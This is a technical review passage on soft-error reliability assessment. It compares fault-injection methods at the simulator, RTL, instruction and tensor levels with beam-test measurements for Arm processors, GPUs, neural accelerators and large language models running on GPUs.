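The raw fault rate depends on how the transistors are made, so Bodmann and colleagues measured it in a neutron beam. They filled the data cache of a real Cortex-A9 with a known pattern, exposed the chip for a few seconds, read the pattern back and counted the flipped bits. They measured 2.59 × 10^−5 FIT per bit and used this value for every structure in the processor, since all of them were made with the same process.

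The AVFs for SDCs in the Cortex-A9 were about 30% for the 32 KB level-1 data cache and 15% for the 512 KB level-2 cache. With those rounded values, the formula gives:

level-1 data cache: 0.30 × 262,144 bits × 2.59 × 10^−5 ≈ 2 FIT

level-2 cache: 0.15 × 4,194,304 bits × 2.59 × 10^−5 ≈ 16 FIT

The level-2 cache has half the AVF but contributes eight times as much, because it has 16 times as many bits. A register file with 128 registers of 32 bits would add only about 0.1 FIT even if every fault in it caused a failure. Protecting the structure with the highest AVF could therefore barely reduce the total FIT rate.

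The sampling margin covers only a small part of the uncertainty in this estimate. With 1,000 injections, the margin for the level-2 cache is about ±3 FIT. But using the raw rate that Agiakatsikas and colleagues measured for memory of the same 28-nanometre generation lowers the total for the two caches from 18 FIT to 1.4 FIT. Running more injections would not reduce that difference.

For the GPUs, Sartzetakis and colleagues took raw rates from earlier publications, using 1.8 × 10^−6 FIT per bit for two 12-nanometre models and 1.2 × 10^−5 for the older, 28-nanometre GTX Titan. Most of the programs had a higher failure rate on the Titan. It has only about a third as much of the tested storage as the RTX 2060, but its raw rate per bit is almost seven times higher.

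### What the simulators leave out

The sum covers only the structures where the tool can inject faults. The table compares gpuFI-4 with GeFIN as Bodmann and colleagues used it on the Cortex-A9.

| Part of the chip | GeFIN | gpuFI-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | Yes | Yes |
| Level-1 data cache | Yes | Yes |
| Level-1 instruction cache | Yes | No |
| Level-2 cache | Yes | Data only |
| Address-translation buffers | Yes | No |
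| GPU shared memory | Not applicable | Yes |
| Arithmetic and control logic | No | No |
| Schedulers | No | No |
| Chip interconnect | No | No |

Bodmann and colleagues injected faults into structures that contain more than 90% of the processor core's static memory cells. These structures include the address-translation buffers, small tables that map the addresses a program uses to physical ones. About 60% of the faults in these buffers caused a crash or a hang, and fewer than 1% caused an SDC, probably because a wrong address usually points to memory that the program is not allowed to access.

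The simulation includes only one Cortex-A9 core, while the real core shares its chip with a second core, reprogrammable logic and other circuits. Bodmann and colleagues expect fault injection to underestimate the real failure rate because it leaves out failures caused by faults in the parts that aren't simulated.

gpuFI-4 has larger gaps. The instruction and constant caches that it skips make up about a quarter of the on-chip storage that Sartzetakis and colleagues list for the RTX 2060. This probably affects DUEs more than SDCs. When Chatzopoulos and colleagues injected faults into the instruction cache of a simulated Arm processor, crashes were about eight times as common as SDCs, because a corrupted instruction is often an illegal one. In gpuFI-4's register-file results, crashes were close to zero for most programs, although there were many timeouts. In neutron tests of neural networks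 on real GPUs, DUEs outnumbered SDCs. The programs differ, so the two results do not contradict each other, but some of the hardware that causes crashes is missing from the simulation.

GPGPU-Sim also does not model error-correcting code (ECC), so gpuFI-4 measures the reliability of an unprotected GPU. Its results can help a designer decide what to protect, but they are not failure rates for a commercial GPU with ECC switched on.

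Toolmakers leave out some structures that the method could reach. gem5-MARVEL can inject faults into the queues that hold pending loads and stores, and into the unit that assigns registers to instructions. For *Comprehensive Failure Analysis against Soft Errors from Hardware and Software Perspectives*, Ko, So and colleagues modified gem5 to reach the pipeline registers, which carry instructions and data from one stage of the processor to the next. These registers hold few bits, but almost all of them are about to be used. In seven ordinary programs on a simple Arm processor, 63% of faults in the pipeline registers caused failures, compared with 40% in the main register file.

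### Simulating the circuit in more detail

Engineers can fill many of these gaps by injecting faults at the register-transfer level (RTL). An RTL description specifies all the registers and the logic between them in enough detail to build the circuit. According to Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos, an injector at this level can in principle reach any logic gate or storage element.

RTL simulation is slow because it is so detailed. Bodmann and colleagues estimate that it is about 1,000 times slower than microarchitectural simulation, so a one-hour microarchitectural run would take about six weeks at RTL. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos consider it impossible to test a full system at RTL, with an operating system and a user program running together. An RTL description also becomes available much later in the design process, when changes cost more.

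The loss of accuracy can be modest for structures that both models contain. In *RT Level vs. Microarchitecture-Level Reliability Assessment*, Chatzidimitriou, Kaliorakis and colleagues (2017) injected faults into microarchitectural and RTL models of the same Cortex-A9, running the same benchmarks. The microarchitectural model was almost 200 times faster. Its AVF differed from the RTL result by an average of 0.7 percentage points for the register file and 3 points for the level-1 data cache, which are relative differences of about 10% and 20%. The comparison doesn't cover logic gates or schedulers, because the microarchitectural model doesn't have them.

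### Injectors for neural accelerators

Many newer chips run neural networks on accelerators, circuits designed for a narrow set of calculations. gem5-MARVEL extends microarchitectural injection to them. One of its test designs, which performs GEMM, keeps an input matrix in one 32 KB buffer and the result in another. The AVF was 87% for the input buffer and 46.8% for the output buffer, and every failure was an SDC.

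Chatzopoulos and colleagues attribute the difference to when the accelerator writes to each buffer. It fills the input buffer once, at the start, so a flipped bit stays there until the calculation uses it. It writes to the output buffer throughout the run, often replacing a wrong number with a correct one. Flipped bits in these buffers cause no crashes because the accelerator never uses the numbers stored there as addresses or instructions.

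The 87% is high partly because the test counts any wrong number in the product as a failure, even one that the later layers of a network would have masked.

The same team compared the accelerator with a RISC-V processor running the same multiplication. The AVF was 67% on the accelerator and 32% on the processor, but the accelerator was much faster. They divided operations per second by AVF and concluded that the accelerator would do more work before a failure. The calculation doesn't support this conclusion because it leaves out the number of bits in each design and the raw fault rate. If the accelerator had many more vulnerable bits, it could fail sooner.

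Most neural network accelerators multiply matrices in a systolic array, a grid of small units that multiply, add and pass numbers to their neighbours on each clock cycle. Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) argue in *ENFOR-SA* that microarchitectural models of these arrays, such as the earlier tool Saca-FI, are adequate for faults in memories and input buffers. However, those models lack the pipeline registers and control signals inside the grid, where a single bit flip can corrupt many outputs.

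ENFOR-SA simulates only the grid at RTL. The network runs as ordinary software until it reaches the layer chosen for the fault. The tool then takes one small block of the layer's matrices, sends it to the RTL model, and flips a bit in one of the grid's units during the multiplication. It puts the result back into the layer's output, and the software finishes the prediction. This method was on average 569 times faster than simulating the whole chip at RTL, and only 6% slower than injecting faults purely in software.

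At that speed, Tonetto and colleagues could inject nearly 42 million faults into ten image classifiers. They counted a fault as harmful only if it changed the network's top label, so their AVF measures critical SDCs and is not comparable with the 87% from gem5-MARVEL. The RTL model leaves out the accelerator's memories, its data-transfer engine and the processor that controls it, so studying faults in those parts requires another method.

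## What is gained and lost by injecting faults in software?

Simulating a GPU's caches and registers takes too long for a large neural network. Hari, Tsai and colleagues report in *SASSIFI* that the GPGPU-Sim simulator executes at most 100,000 warp instructions per second on one processor core. A warp is a group of 32 threads that run the same instruction together. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* reports that a language model needed trillions of instructions to process one passage of text. Even one trillion instructions, counted separately for each thread, would take the simulator about three and a half days. At that length, the study's 4,000 runs per model would take about 40 years.

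Engineers can avoid this delay by running the program on a real GPU and corrupting values with software. Instruction-level tools change the result of a machine instruction, such as an addition. Tensor-level tools work inside a deep-learning framework such as PyTorch and change a number in the network's weights or activations (the outputs of its layers). Because both kinds of tool use a real GPU, the tests can cover models with billions of parameters. But the tests start with a wrong value inserted by software, so they don't measure how often a particle strike would produce that value.

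### Corrupting an instruction

Hari and colleagues at Nvidia built SASSIFI, a fault injector for the company's GPUs. It first runs the program without faults and counts the executed instructions. It then picks one of them at random, runs the program again, and changes the result that the instruction has just written to a register. For example, if the instruction adds 1.5 and 2.0, flipping the top fraction bit changes the result from 3.5 to 2.5. After that, the test proceeds as in a simulator.

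A SASSIFI user can flip one or two bits of a value, or replace the whole value with zero or a random number, in one thread or in all threads of a warp. SASSIFI can also send a correct result to the wrong register or memory address.

Hari and colleagues used SASSIFI to inject 1,000 single-bit flips into each of 18 general programs. In every program, at least 60% of the faults were masked, and between 0% and 21% caused silent data corruptions (SDCs). SASSIFI ran 13 to 254 million warp instructions per second, at least 130 times as many as GPGPU-Sim. Programs still took up to 166 times as long as normal, because SASSIFI adds its own code around every instruction it might count or corrupt.

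SASSIFI inserts that code when the program is compiled, so the user needs the source code. Neural networks often call precompiled libraries whose source is not available. *NVBitFI* (Tsai, Hari and colleagues, 2021) presents a later Nvidia tool that needs no source code because it inserts its code while the program is running, and only into the GPU functions chosen for injection.

Neither tool can access the GPU's schedulers, pipeline registers or cache circuits. An engineer can imitate a scheduler fault by corrupting a whole warp, but has to guess how often a real fault would have that effect. For this reason, Hari and colleagues warn that results from corrupted instructions do not translate directly into an AVF. An engineer needs a lower-level simulator or a beam test to find out how hardware faults appear in instructions.

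SASSIFI has a separate mode for estimating the AVF of the register file. It picks a random register that the program has reserved, flips a bit if the program reads that register before overwriting it, and then corrects for idle registers as gpuFI-4 does. For single-bit flips, the estimated AVF for SDCs was 7.5% in CoMD, a molecular simulation, and 0.7% in Lulesh, a fluid simulation.

### What the SVF measures

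An instruction-level test normally gives a software vulnerability factor (SVF), the probability that a fault placed in the result of an executed instruction causes a visible error:

SVF = (SDCs + DUEs) / faults injected into instruction results

The formula looks like the one for AVF, but here every fault lands in a value the program has just computed, so none lands in a bit that holds nothing useful.

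The SVF also doesn't account for how long each value stays in the hardware. A value held in a register for 1,000 cycles is 1,000 times as likely to be hit by a particle as one held for a single cycle, but an injector that picks instructions at random corrupts both equally often.

An SVF also leaves out masking by the hardware, for example when a cache discards a corrupted copy of a number and the program later loads the correct one from a lower level of memory.

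Other faults reach the output without passing through an instruction. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos describe a program that has finished writing its results to a cache. If a bit flips there before the hardware copies the results to a disk or network device, the output is wrong even though every instruction ran correctly. Such faults caused an average of 29%, and at most 62%, of the effects that emerged from the hardware in their simulated Arm processors.

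### Does the SVF rank programs correctly?

An SVF could still be useful if it reliably showed which of two programs was more vulnerable. Yang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 11 general GPU programs. They measured SVFs with NVBitFI on a real Tesla V100, and AVFs with gpuFI-4 on a simulated Quadro GV100, a GPU with nearly the same design. The AVF experiments took 1,258 machine days on single processor cores, compared with 10 for the SVF experiments.

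The two methods put 23 of the 55 possible pairs of programs (42%) in opposite order. Random ordering would do so for about 50%. Restricting the AVF to the register file still left 23 pairs in opposite order. When Yang and colleagues compared faults in the caches with faults in the instructions that load data from memory, they found 32 pairs in opposite order.

The clearest example is LUD, a program that splits a matrix into two triangular ones. By SVF, LUD was among the most vulnerable programs, and 74.47% of the faults injected into it caused SDCs. By AVF, its SDC rate was extremely low, and it was less vulnerable overall than HotSpot, a program that simulates heat in a chip. An engineer who relied on SVF would protect LUD first, although the priorities by AVF were HotSpot and two other programs.

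Almost any wrong number in LUD's calculation spreads to its output, which explains the high SVF. However, the LUD function that Yang and colleagues examined uses less of the GPU's storage than HotSpot does, so more of the faults land where there is no useful data. For example, one program might use 2% of the register file, with 75% of the faults in that part causing errors, while another uses 30%, with only 20% of the faults in that part causing errors. Their AVFs would be 1.5% and 6%, so the first program would be a quarter as vulnerable as the second despite its much higher SVF.

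Low hardware use did not explain every disagreement, but in all 40 pairs of GPU functions where one function had both a lower SVF and lower hardware use than the other, that function also had a lower AVF.

The AVF, which Yang and colleagues call the "ground truth", also came from a simulation. gpuFI-4 leaves out schedulers, arithmetic units and ECC, and GPGPU-Sim is not an official Nvidia model. The study also counted every pair as either agreeing or disagreeing, however close the two programs were, so sampling error may have determined how some pairs were counted. The only program related to neural networks was backpropagation. The 42% therefore shows that the two methods often disagree on general programs, but the study did not measure how often the SVF would misrank two neural networks on a real GPU.

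Even two instruction-level tests can give different results for the same program. Hari and colleagues also ran LUD, and none of their programs had an SDC rate above 21%, compared with 74.47% for LUD with NVBitFI. The teams used different generations of GPU, and differences in the input or in how they checked the output could also have contributed to the gap.

### A case for simple injectors

In *Quantitative Cross-Layer Evaluation of Transient-Fault Injection Techniques for Algorithm Comparison* (2019), Schirmeier and Breddemann asked whether simple injectors are good enough for choosing between algorithms, such as two ways of sorting a list, and reached a more favourable conclusion.

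Researchers put 16 copies of the Arm Cortex-M0, a small processor without caches, on a reprogrammable chip and added circuits that could invert the output of any of the processor's 20,956 gates for one cycle. They used these gate-level faults as the reference for testing four simpler techniques on 18 programs, with 20,000 injections for each program and technique.

The raw percentages were often far off, with SDC rates up to 13.7 times the gate-level value. Ranking the programs by SDC rate put 16 to 23 of the 153 pairs in the wrong order, depending on the technique. Schirmeier and Breddemann then ranked them by an estimated failure count:

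failure count = SDC rate × run time in cycles × number of possible fault locations

Run time matters because a longer run gives particles more chances to strike. In one set of tests, bubblesort took 34 times as many cycles as quicksort to sort its list. If a fault were equally likely to cause an SDC in either program, bubblesort would produce 34 times as many wrong results per completed run.

| Where the simple technique injects faults | Pairs misordered by SDC rate | Pairs misordered by failure count |
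|---|---|---|
| Any flip-flop, one bit | 16 | 4 |
| A register, one bit at a random time | 18 | 3 |
| A register, eight adjacent bits at a random time | 18 | 4 |
| A register, when an instruction writes to it | 23 | 22 |

With the failure count, three of the four techniques misordered only 3 or 4 pairs. Much of this improvement probably comes from the programs' run times, which varied by a factor of more than 1,000. The run times are the same for every technique, so they push the rankings towards agreement. The failure count also measures failures per completed task, whereas a FIT rate measures failures per hour.

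Injecting faults when an instruction writes to a register still did badly, and this is the technique closest to what SASSIFI and NVBitFI normally do. The poor result surprised Schirmeier and Breddemann because other researchers consider the technique a good model of faults inside a processor. Their study therefore supports flipping register bits at random times on a small processor, but gives little support to using an SVF.

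More complex hardware may make SVF less reliable. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos tested two larger Arm processors and found that SVF and AVF ranked 14% of program pairs in opposite order on the Cortex-A57 and 29% on the more powerful Cortex-A72. Yang and colleagues suggest that the 42% on GPUs is higher because programs leave much of a GPU's large register file unused. The studies used different programs, so hardware may not explain the whole increase.

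### Corrupting weights and activations

Tensor-level tools such as PyTorchFI and TensorFI work with the network's layers rather than the instructions that compute them. PyTorch lets users attach a function called a hook to a layer, and runs the hook every time it runs the layer. The hook can flip a bit in a weight before the layer uses it, or in an activation after the layer computes it.

In *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025) built such a tool for networks that use 8-bit integers. They flipped bits in the inputs, weights, biases, accumulated sums and outputs of two image classifiers. The 32-bit biases and sums were the most sensitive. Their top bits usually hold no information, so a flip there turns a small number into a huge one.

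Vinck and colleagues assumed that the accelerator's control circuits were protected and that no particle flipped more than one bit. They describe injection in a deep-learning library as less accurate than lower-level methods but faster and independent of the hardware.

Because of that independence, the same test applies to a GPU, a TPU or a chip that does not exist yet. But the tool also has no information about how a particular chip carries out the calculation. A GPU divides a large matrix multiplication among thousands of threads, and may combine several operations in one function without storing the intermediate results. A hook can change only the tensors that PyTorch makes available.

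The tool also leaves the program's instructions and memory addresses intact, so it misses the crashes caused by bit flips in them. This is a large omission because DUEs were more common than SDCs in the neutron tests of neural networks on GPUs.

### Two tests of language models

*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* tested six models on an Nvidia A100 with a modified version of NVBitFI. The models came from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. Unlike the original tool, the modified version flips a bit in a register that an instruction is about to read, and it can inject several faults in one run.

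The main experiment had 4,000 runs per model. On average, 21.7% of runs with one fault ended in an SDC or a DUE, compared with 85.6% of runs with eight faults. Only the one-fault result represents natural conditions. If each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of causing a failure, 86% of runs with eight faults would fail, so the faults seem to have acted almost independently.

Most failures were detected unrecoverable errors (DUEs). For flips in the lowest 13 bits of a register, the DUE rate averaged 17%, while the silent data corruption (SDC) rate stayed below 1%. Most DUEs came from invalid memory addresses, register numbers or instruction operands. The SDC rate rose sharply only at the top exponent bit, reaching about 24% in the GPT-2 and Llama models. Of the 200 SDCs that the researchers traced to their causes, 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong addresses, which a tensor-level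 tool could not have reproduced.

Within each family, a fault was less likely to make the larger model fail. The larger model may not fail less often in use, however, because it executes more instructions for each answer, which gives particles more time to strike.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) tested larger models with LLMFI, a tensor-level fault injection tool. The models were Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B and Gemma-7B, which have 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters, and the 13 tasks included multiple-choice questions, mathematics and coding. The tests took about 3,000 A100 hours. LLMFI slowed each run by only 10% to 15%.

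In each trial, LLMFI flips one bit. A flip in an activation represents a fault in the arithmetic circuits and directly affects one calculation, while a flip in a weight represents a fault in memory and remains for the rest of the answer. LLMFI can inject the fault while the model processes the prompt, produces the first token (a word or part of a word), or produces a later one.

The table gives the average accuracy of the three models when the fault occurred during the first token.

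| Task | No fault | Flipped activation | Flipped weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, science questions | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.8% |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 83.7% | 79.5% | 83.1% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 61.2% | 60.0% | 59.0% |
| HumanEval, writing code | 42.4% | 38.5% | 37.4% |

In the question-answering tasks, the first token is the answer, so a wrong activation while the model generates it does the most damage. In mathematics and coding, the answer is much longer, and a wrong weight can affect every token that follows.

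These results do not account for how likely a fault is at each stage. A 500-token answer takes about 500 passes through the network, and only one of them produces the first token. Even if a fault during that pass is the most harmful, a particle is much more likely to strike during one of the others.

Tensor-level injection can represent masking that occurs in the network itself. Huang and colleagues also tested a 41.9-billion-parameter version of Phi that uses only some of its weights for each token. On ARC, a flipped weight during prompt reading lowered this model's accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the smaller model, which uses all its weights. Many of the flips in the larger model landed in weights that it didn't use.

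The weight results assume that ECC does not correct the fault. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that ECC may repair single flips in a GPU's main memory, but argue that not all hardware has full protection. They also flipped two bits in the same weight of Phi while it read the prompt. Average accuracy over the 13 tasks fell from 65.5% without faults to 64.0% with one flip and 61.9% with two. The usual ECC would detect a double flip in one word and report an error, so these results apply to memory without that protection.

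The two studies also define harm differently, which makes their percentages impossible to compare.

| | Instruction-level study | LLMFI |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool corrupts | A register that an instruction reads | A weight or an activation |
| Assumed starting point | A fault has reached a register in use | A fault has reached a tensor |
| Crashes from wrong addresses | Included | Not represented |
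| Measure of harm | Any changed token, or a DUE | Loss of accuracy |

The instruction-level study counts even a harmless change of wording as an SDC. LLMFI's measure can miss changed answers, because a fault that corrects a wrong answer cancels out one that makes a right answer wrong. If faults make 5% of the answers wrong and correct another 2%, accuracy falls by only 3 percentage points although 7% of the answers have changed.

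## Does microarchitectural injection match beam results on processors?

Yang and colleagues used a simulation as the ground truth when they tested software injection. To check the simulation itself, researchers have to run the same programs on the real chip in a beam and compare the failure rates.

Chatzidimitriou, Bodmann and colleagues (2019), in *Demystifying Soft Error Assessment Strategies on ARM CPUs*, compared injection with beam testing on the Arm Cortex-A9. They ran 13 ordinary programs under Linux in a neutron beam and injected more than 80,000 faults into a model of the processor. For most programs, injection predicted the rates of SDCs and application crashes well. It predicted far too few system crashes, which they attribute to proprietary parts of the hardware that the simulator cannot model. The two methods' total error rates always differed by less than a factor of ten.

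Bodmann and colleagues then added a second processor, the Cortex-A5, and repeated the tests without an operating system. Their study used 176,000 GeFIN injections and 1,600 hours of beam time.

### Matching the two set-ups

The Cortex-A5 is a simple processor that executes instructions in order, and its chip contains little else. The Cortex-A9 is more complex and can reorder instructions. It is part of a system-on-chip (SoC) that also holds a second A9 core, reprogrammable logic and many communication interfaces. The researchers switched off the second core and left the reprogrammable logic unused. Neither processor had ECC, and the beam was narrow enough to miss the main memory.

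Each of the four programs (the checksum, Fourier transform, sort and matrix multiplication) ran on both processors, with and without Linux, for at least 100 hours in the beam. The beam tests and the simulations used the same source code, compiler, compiler options and input data. The Linux versions differed slightly because no single version ran on every platform.

A simulated processor can still behave differently from the real one, so the researchers compared seven hardware counters, including clock cycles, mispredicted branches and level-1 cache misses. An earlier and shorter account, *Impact of Cores Integration and Operating System on ARM Processors Reliability* (Bodmann, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2020), reports that about 70% of the counters agreed to within 1%. None of the seven covered the level-2 cache, the largest structure in both processors.

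The researchers obtained the raw fault rates per bit by testing the level-1 data caches in the same beam, so an error in the neutron flux affects the predictions and the measurements equally. The A5, made in an older 65-nanometre process, had a raw fault rate of 2.37 × 10^−4 FIT per bit, about nine times the A9's.

### Silent data corruptions

The table gives the SDC rate in FIT measured in the beam, then the rate predicted by injection. The predicted rates are calculated from the beam rates and the ratios that Bodmann and colleagues published, who gave no ratio for the checksum without Linux.

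| Program | A5 | A5 with Linux | A9 | A9 with Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | 5.7 / – | 13.7 / 4.9 | 34.2 / – | 7.0 / 0.7 |
| Fourier transform | 40.5 / 38 | 78.9 / 45 | 1.9 / 17 | 28.0 / 38 |
| Sort | 40.6 / 28 | 90.7 / 21 | 70.5 / 29 | 126 / 42 |
| Matrix multiplication | 8.0 / 29 | 53.9 / 31 | 0.6 / 24 | 1.7 / 26 |

In 10 of the 14 cases, the prediction was within a factor of five of the measurement. All four exceptions were on the A9. The paper's text lists only matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform as exceptions, but its chart shows that the checksum under Linux was also one, where the measurement was more than nine times the prediction.

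Bodmann and colleagues conclude that injection can accurately predict a chip's SDC rate before the chip is manufactured. This is fair for the rate's overall scale, since the predictions were in the right range for two processors whose raw fault rates differ ninefold and whose level-2 caches differ fourfold in size.

Injection was much worse at predicting how error rates differ between programs. Leaving out the checksum, all the predictions lie between 17 and 45 FIT, while the measured rates run from 0.6 to 126. Guessing 30 FIT for every program on either processor would have been within a factor of five in 11 of the 14 cases. Nobody could have picked that number without the beam results, so injection still provided information, but mostly about the processor rather than the program.

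Averages hide this weakness. For the three programs that ran on the A9 without Linux, the mean prediction was 23 FIT and the mean measurement was 24 FIT, even though two predictions were too high by factors of 9 and 39 and the third was too low.

Injection also captured the effect of Linux less accurately than Bodmann and colleagues suggest. When the Fourier transform, the sort and the matrix multiplication ran under Linux on the A5, their average SDC rate in the beam rose by a factor of 2.5, but the predicted average barely changed. On the A9, the measured average rose by a factor of 2.1 and the predicted average by a factor of 1.5. The paper describes injection as highly accurate in capturing this effect, but its figures support that only loosely for the A9 and not at all for the A5.

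### Crashes and the rest of the chip

Without an operating system, a DUE hangs the program and the processor. For runs under Linux, Bodmann and colleagues distinguish application crashes, after which Linux can restart the program, from system crashes, which require a reboot.

| Type of crash | Prediction for the A5 | Prediction for the A9 |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash, without Linux | 1.1 to 6.6 times too high | 12 to 244 times too low |
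| Application crash, with Linux | 1.2 to 3.1 times too high | 13 to 100 times too low |
| System crash, with Linux | from 1.2 times too high to 4.7 times too low | 10 to 62 times too low |

The researchers attribute the A9's extra crashes to the rest of the SoC. A neutron can corrupt the interconnect, which carries data between parts of the chip, or the logic that coordinates those parts, and the simulator includes neither. They estimate that, averaged over the programs, integration into the SoC multiplied the DUE rate by about 98 and the SDC rate by only 1.3. If they are right, a corrupted interconnect usually stops the processor and seldom causes a silent error in its output.

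Some of the evidence is consistent with system crashes coming from hardware that every program depends on. On the A9, the crash rate varied only from 91 to 165 FIT between programs. *When Linux Meets Radiation*, by Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, reports a similar result for three newer small computers running Linux in a proton beam. The computers crashed after less than three minutes on average, and a heavy workload did not make them crash any sooner.

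Other results are harder to explain. Without Linux, the A9's crash rate was 3.8 FIT for the checksum and 265 FIT for the sort, although the rest of the chip was the same. The sort also had the largest gap, a factor of 244. Yet Bodmann and colleagues say that a program running without Linux is unaffected by errors in interfaces it does not use, which should make the SoC matter less. Either faults outside the A9 core affect some programs far more than others, or the model also leaves out something inside the core.

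The A5 and A9 also differ in their manufacturer, transistor size and internal design, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of integration. A better-controlled experiment would test the same core alone and inside an SoC.

The later study also conflicts with the 2019 study, which used the same simulator and kind of processor. The 2019 study predicted application crashes well for most programs, but the later study's predictions were at least 13 times too low for all four programs. The later paper says that DUE predictions also differed significantly in 2019, but does not discuss application crashes separately.

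Linux makes crashes more common because it adds code and data that a fault can corrupt. In the beam, it raised the average DUE rate from 2.3 to 17.1 FIT on the A5 and from 80.8 to 210 FIT on the A9. Across both processors, Bodmann and colleagues reported an increase of 5.1 times in the beam and 3.5 times in simulation, so injection reproduced much of the effect.

In the simulation, when the sort ran on the A9 without an operating system, most of the harmful faults in the level-2 cache caused SDCs. Under Linux, most of them caused crashes instead, probably because the operating system stopped the program before it could finish with a wrong answer.

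### The problem with matrix multiplication

None of these experiments ran a full neural network. The closest program to one was matrix multiplication, which had the worst SDC predictions of any program on the A9. Injection overestimated its SDC rate by a factor of 39 without Linux and 15 with it.

Bodmann and colleagues suggest that the beam probably produced too few errors to give a reliable rate. They do not publish the count, but their other figures allow an estimate. At the flux they quote, 100 hours in the beam would have produced about 58 errors without Linux and 165 with it. Their conversion into years of natural exposure implies a beam ten times weaker, which would make the counts about 6 and 17.

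Even with the lower error counts, statistical uncertainty cannot explain the gap. If the researchers saw six errors, the 95% upper limit is 13, so the true rate could be about 2.2 times the measured one, which would reduce the overestimate from 39 times to 18. For 17 errors, the same calculation reduces the other overestimate from 15 times to about 10.

The 2020 paper makes the explanation even less likely, because it reports 95% confidence intervals below 15% of the measured value for its beam results, which include matrix multiplication. An interval of ±15% requires about 170 observed errors. The two papers report identical raw fault rates per bit, so they probably share much of their beam data.

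Under Linux, the A5's measured rate for matrix multiplication was 53.9 FIT, within a factor of two of the prediction. The A9's bits are nine times less sensitive, so the same number of vulnerable bits would give it a rate of about 6 FIT. Its larger level-2 cache and higher AVFs should give it more vulnerable bits and therefore a higher rate, but the rate measured in the beam was only 1.7 FIT.

One possible cause is the level-2 cache. The program multiplies 400 by 400 matrices, and its three matrices take up about 1.9 MB, nearly four times the size of the A9's cache. At any moment, most of the data is in main memory, outside the beam. The prediction therefore depends on which parts of the matrices are in the cache and for how long, and the researchers did not check this against the real chip. An undetected problem in the beam test could also have made the measured rate too low, and the published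 data are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Adding SDCs and crashes together makes the prediction look much more accurate than it is. For matrix multiplication on the A9 under Linux, the predicted total is about 28 FIT and the measured total is about 109, less than four times as high. But nearly all the predicted failures were SDCs, while nearly all the measured ones were crashes. An engineer who relied on the prediction would protect the data in the caches without addressing the main cause of failure.

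### Using the beam to calibrate software injection

Building a detailed model of a processor takes time, and for many commercial chips only the manufacturer has the necessary information. In *Accurate FIT Rate Estimation Through High-Level Software Fault Injection*, Bodmann, Oliveira and Rech tried to do without such a model. They kept the raw sensitivity per bit they had measured in the beam, but injected the faults into a program's variables on the real A5 and A9.

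Their tool, CAROL-FI, overwrites a variable with random bits and records whether the program's output changes. The share of such faults that cause an error is the program vulnerability factor (PVF). The researchers then estimated the program's cross section:

cross section = sum over variables of (PVF × size in bits × share of run time in use × share that fits in the cache × cross section per bit)

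The last three terms describe hardware that a software injector cannot access. A neutron can corrupt a variable only while the variable is in use and in the part of the chip exposed to the beam, and larger variables are more likely to be hit.

On the A5, these corrections brought the predicted SDC rate much closer to the measured rate, which averaged 58.7 FIT across eight programs. The prediction was 620 FIT when it used only the PVF, the size and the sensitivity per bit. Allowing for the time in use reduced it to 433 FIT, and also allowing for the size of the cache reduced it to 71.6 FIT, about 20% above the measured rate.

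On the A9, the final estimate averaged 37.6 FIT, 26% below the 51.0 FIT measured in the beam. The paper reports a 35% underestimate, which is the gap as a share of the estimate rather than of the measured rate.

Large errors again cancel out in the average. On the A9, the estimate for the checksum was 33 times too low, partly because the operating system holds the file being checked, where CAROL-FI cannot inject faults. The estimate for the 400-by-400 matrix multiplication was 43 times too high. This program was the least vulnerable of the eight in the beam, but the estimates ranked it third most vulnerable. The estimate for a smaller multiplication, of 128-by-128 matrices, was about six times too high.

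Two different kinds of injection therefore overestimated the same program by a wide margin. Their agreement is weaker evidence against the beam result than it seems, because both predictions used the same raw fault rate, and the second paper compares its estimate with what appears to be the same beam measurement. Only a new beam test of matrix multiplication on the A9 would show whether the original rate was right.

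The researchers also tried multiplying by the number of instructions the processor completes per cycle. This improved some predictions for matrix multiplication but made the averages worse. They picked the best of their four formulas by comparing them with the beam results, so that formula's accuracy on a new processor is unknown. For crashes, the same approach was wrong by three to six orders of magnitude.

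### Trikarenos: simulating the whole chip

The designers of Trikarenos could avoid the A9's main difficulty because they had the complete design of their 28-nanometre chip. The chip has three identical RISC-V cores that run the same program in step. A voting circuit compares their outputs, and if one core's output differs, the chip restores all three to the same state. ECC protects the memory.

Their simulation modelled individual gates, in more detail than the microarchitectural models of the Arm processors. They injected 100,000 faults into the chip's 20,921 flip-flops while it ran CoreMark, a standard processor benchmark, followed by a short test of the registers. About 12.3% of the faults triggered a recovery by the voting circuit, and 0.9% made the program hang, stop with an error or give a wrong result. None of the 34,524 faults inside the three cores caused such a failure.

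In the neutron beam, the chip corrected 18,786 memory errors, recovered from 13 disagreements between cores and never crashed. In the proton beam, it recovered 11 times and crashed once. *Trikarenos* combines the two methods to work out how sensitive a flip-flop is:

cross section per flip-flop = cross section for recoveries / (share of faults that trigger a recovery × number of flip-flops)

For neutrons, the result is about 1.0 × 10^−14 square centimetres, close to the 1.1 × 10^−14 that the designers measured for a memory bit. It also agrees with an earlier measurement of another 28-nanometre chip.

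This calculation starts from the beam result, so it does not predict it. The same numbers can test the simulation if one assumes, as Bodmann and colleagues did, that every storage cell is as sensitive as a memory bit. The simulation then predicts about 19 recoveries in the neutron beam and 8 in the proton beam, compared with the 13 and 11 observed. It also predicts about two failures across both beams, and one occurred. With so few events, all these differences could be due to chance.

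The simulation also supports the idea that the parts of a chip outside the cores can cause more failures than their size suggests. The interconnect contains only 5% of the flip-flops but accounted for 73% of the failures. The debug module, which engineers use to load and inspect programs, accounted for another 18%, and the designers trace the one crash in the proton beam to it. These shares are high partly because the voting circuit already protects the cores, so most of the remaining failures have to come from elsewhere.

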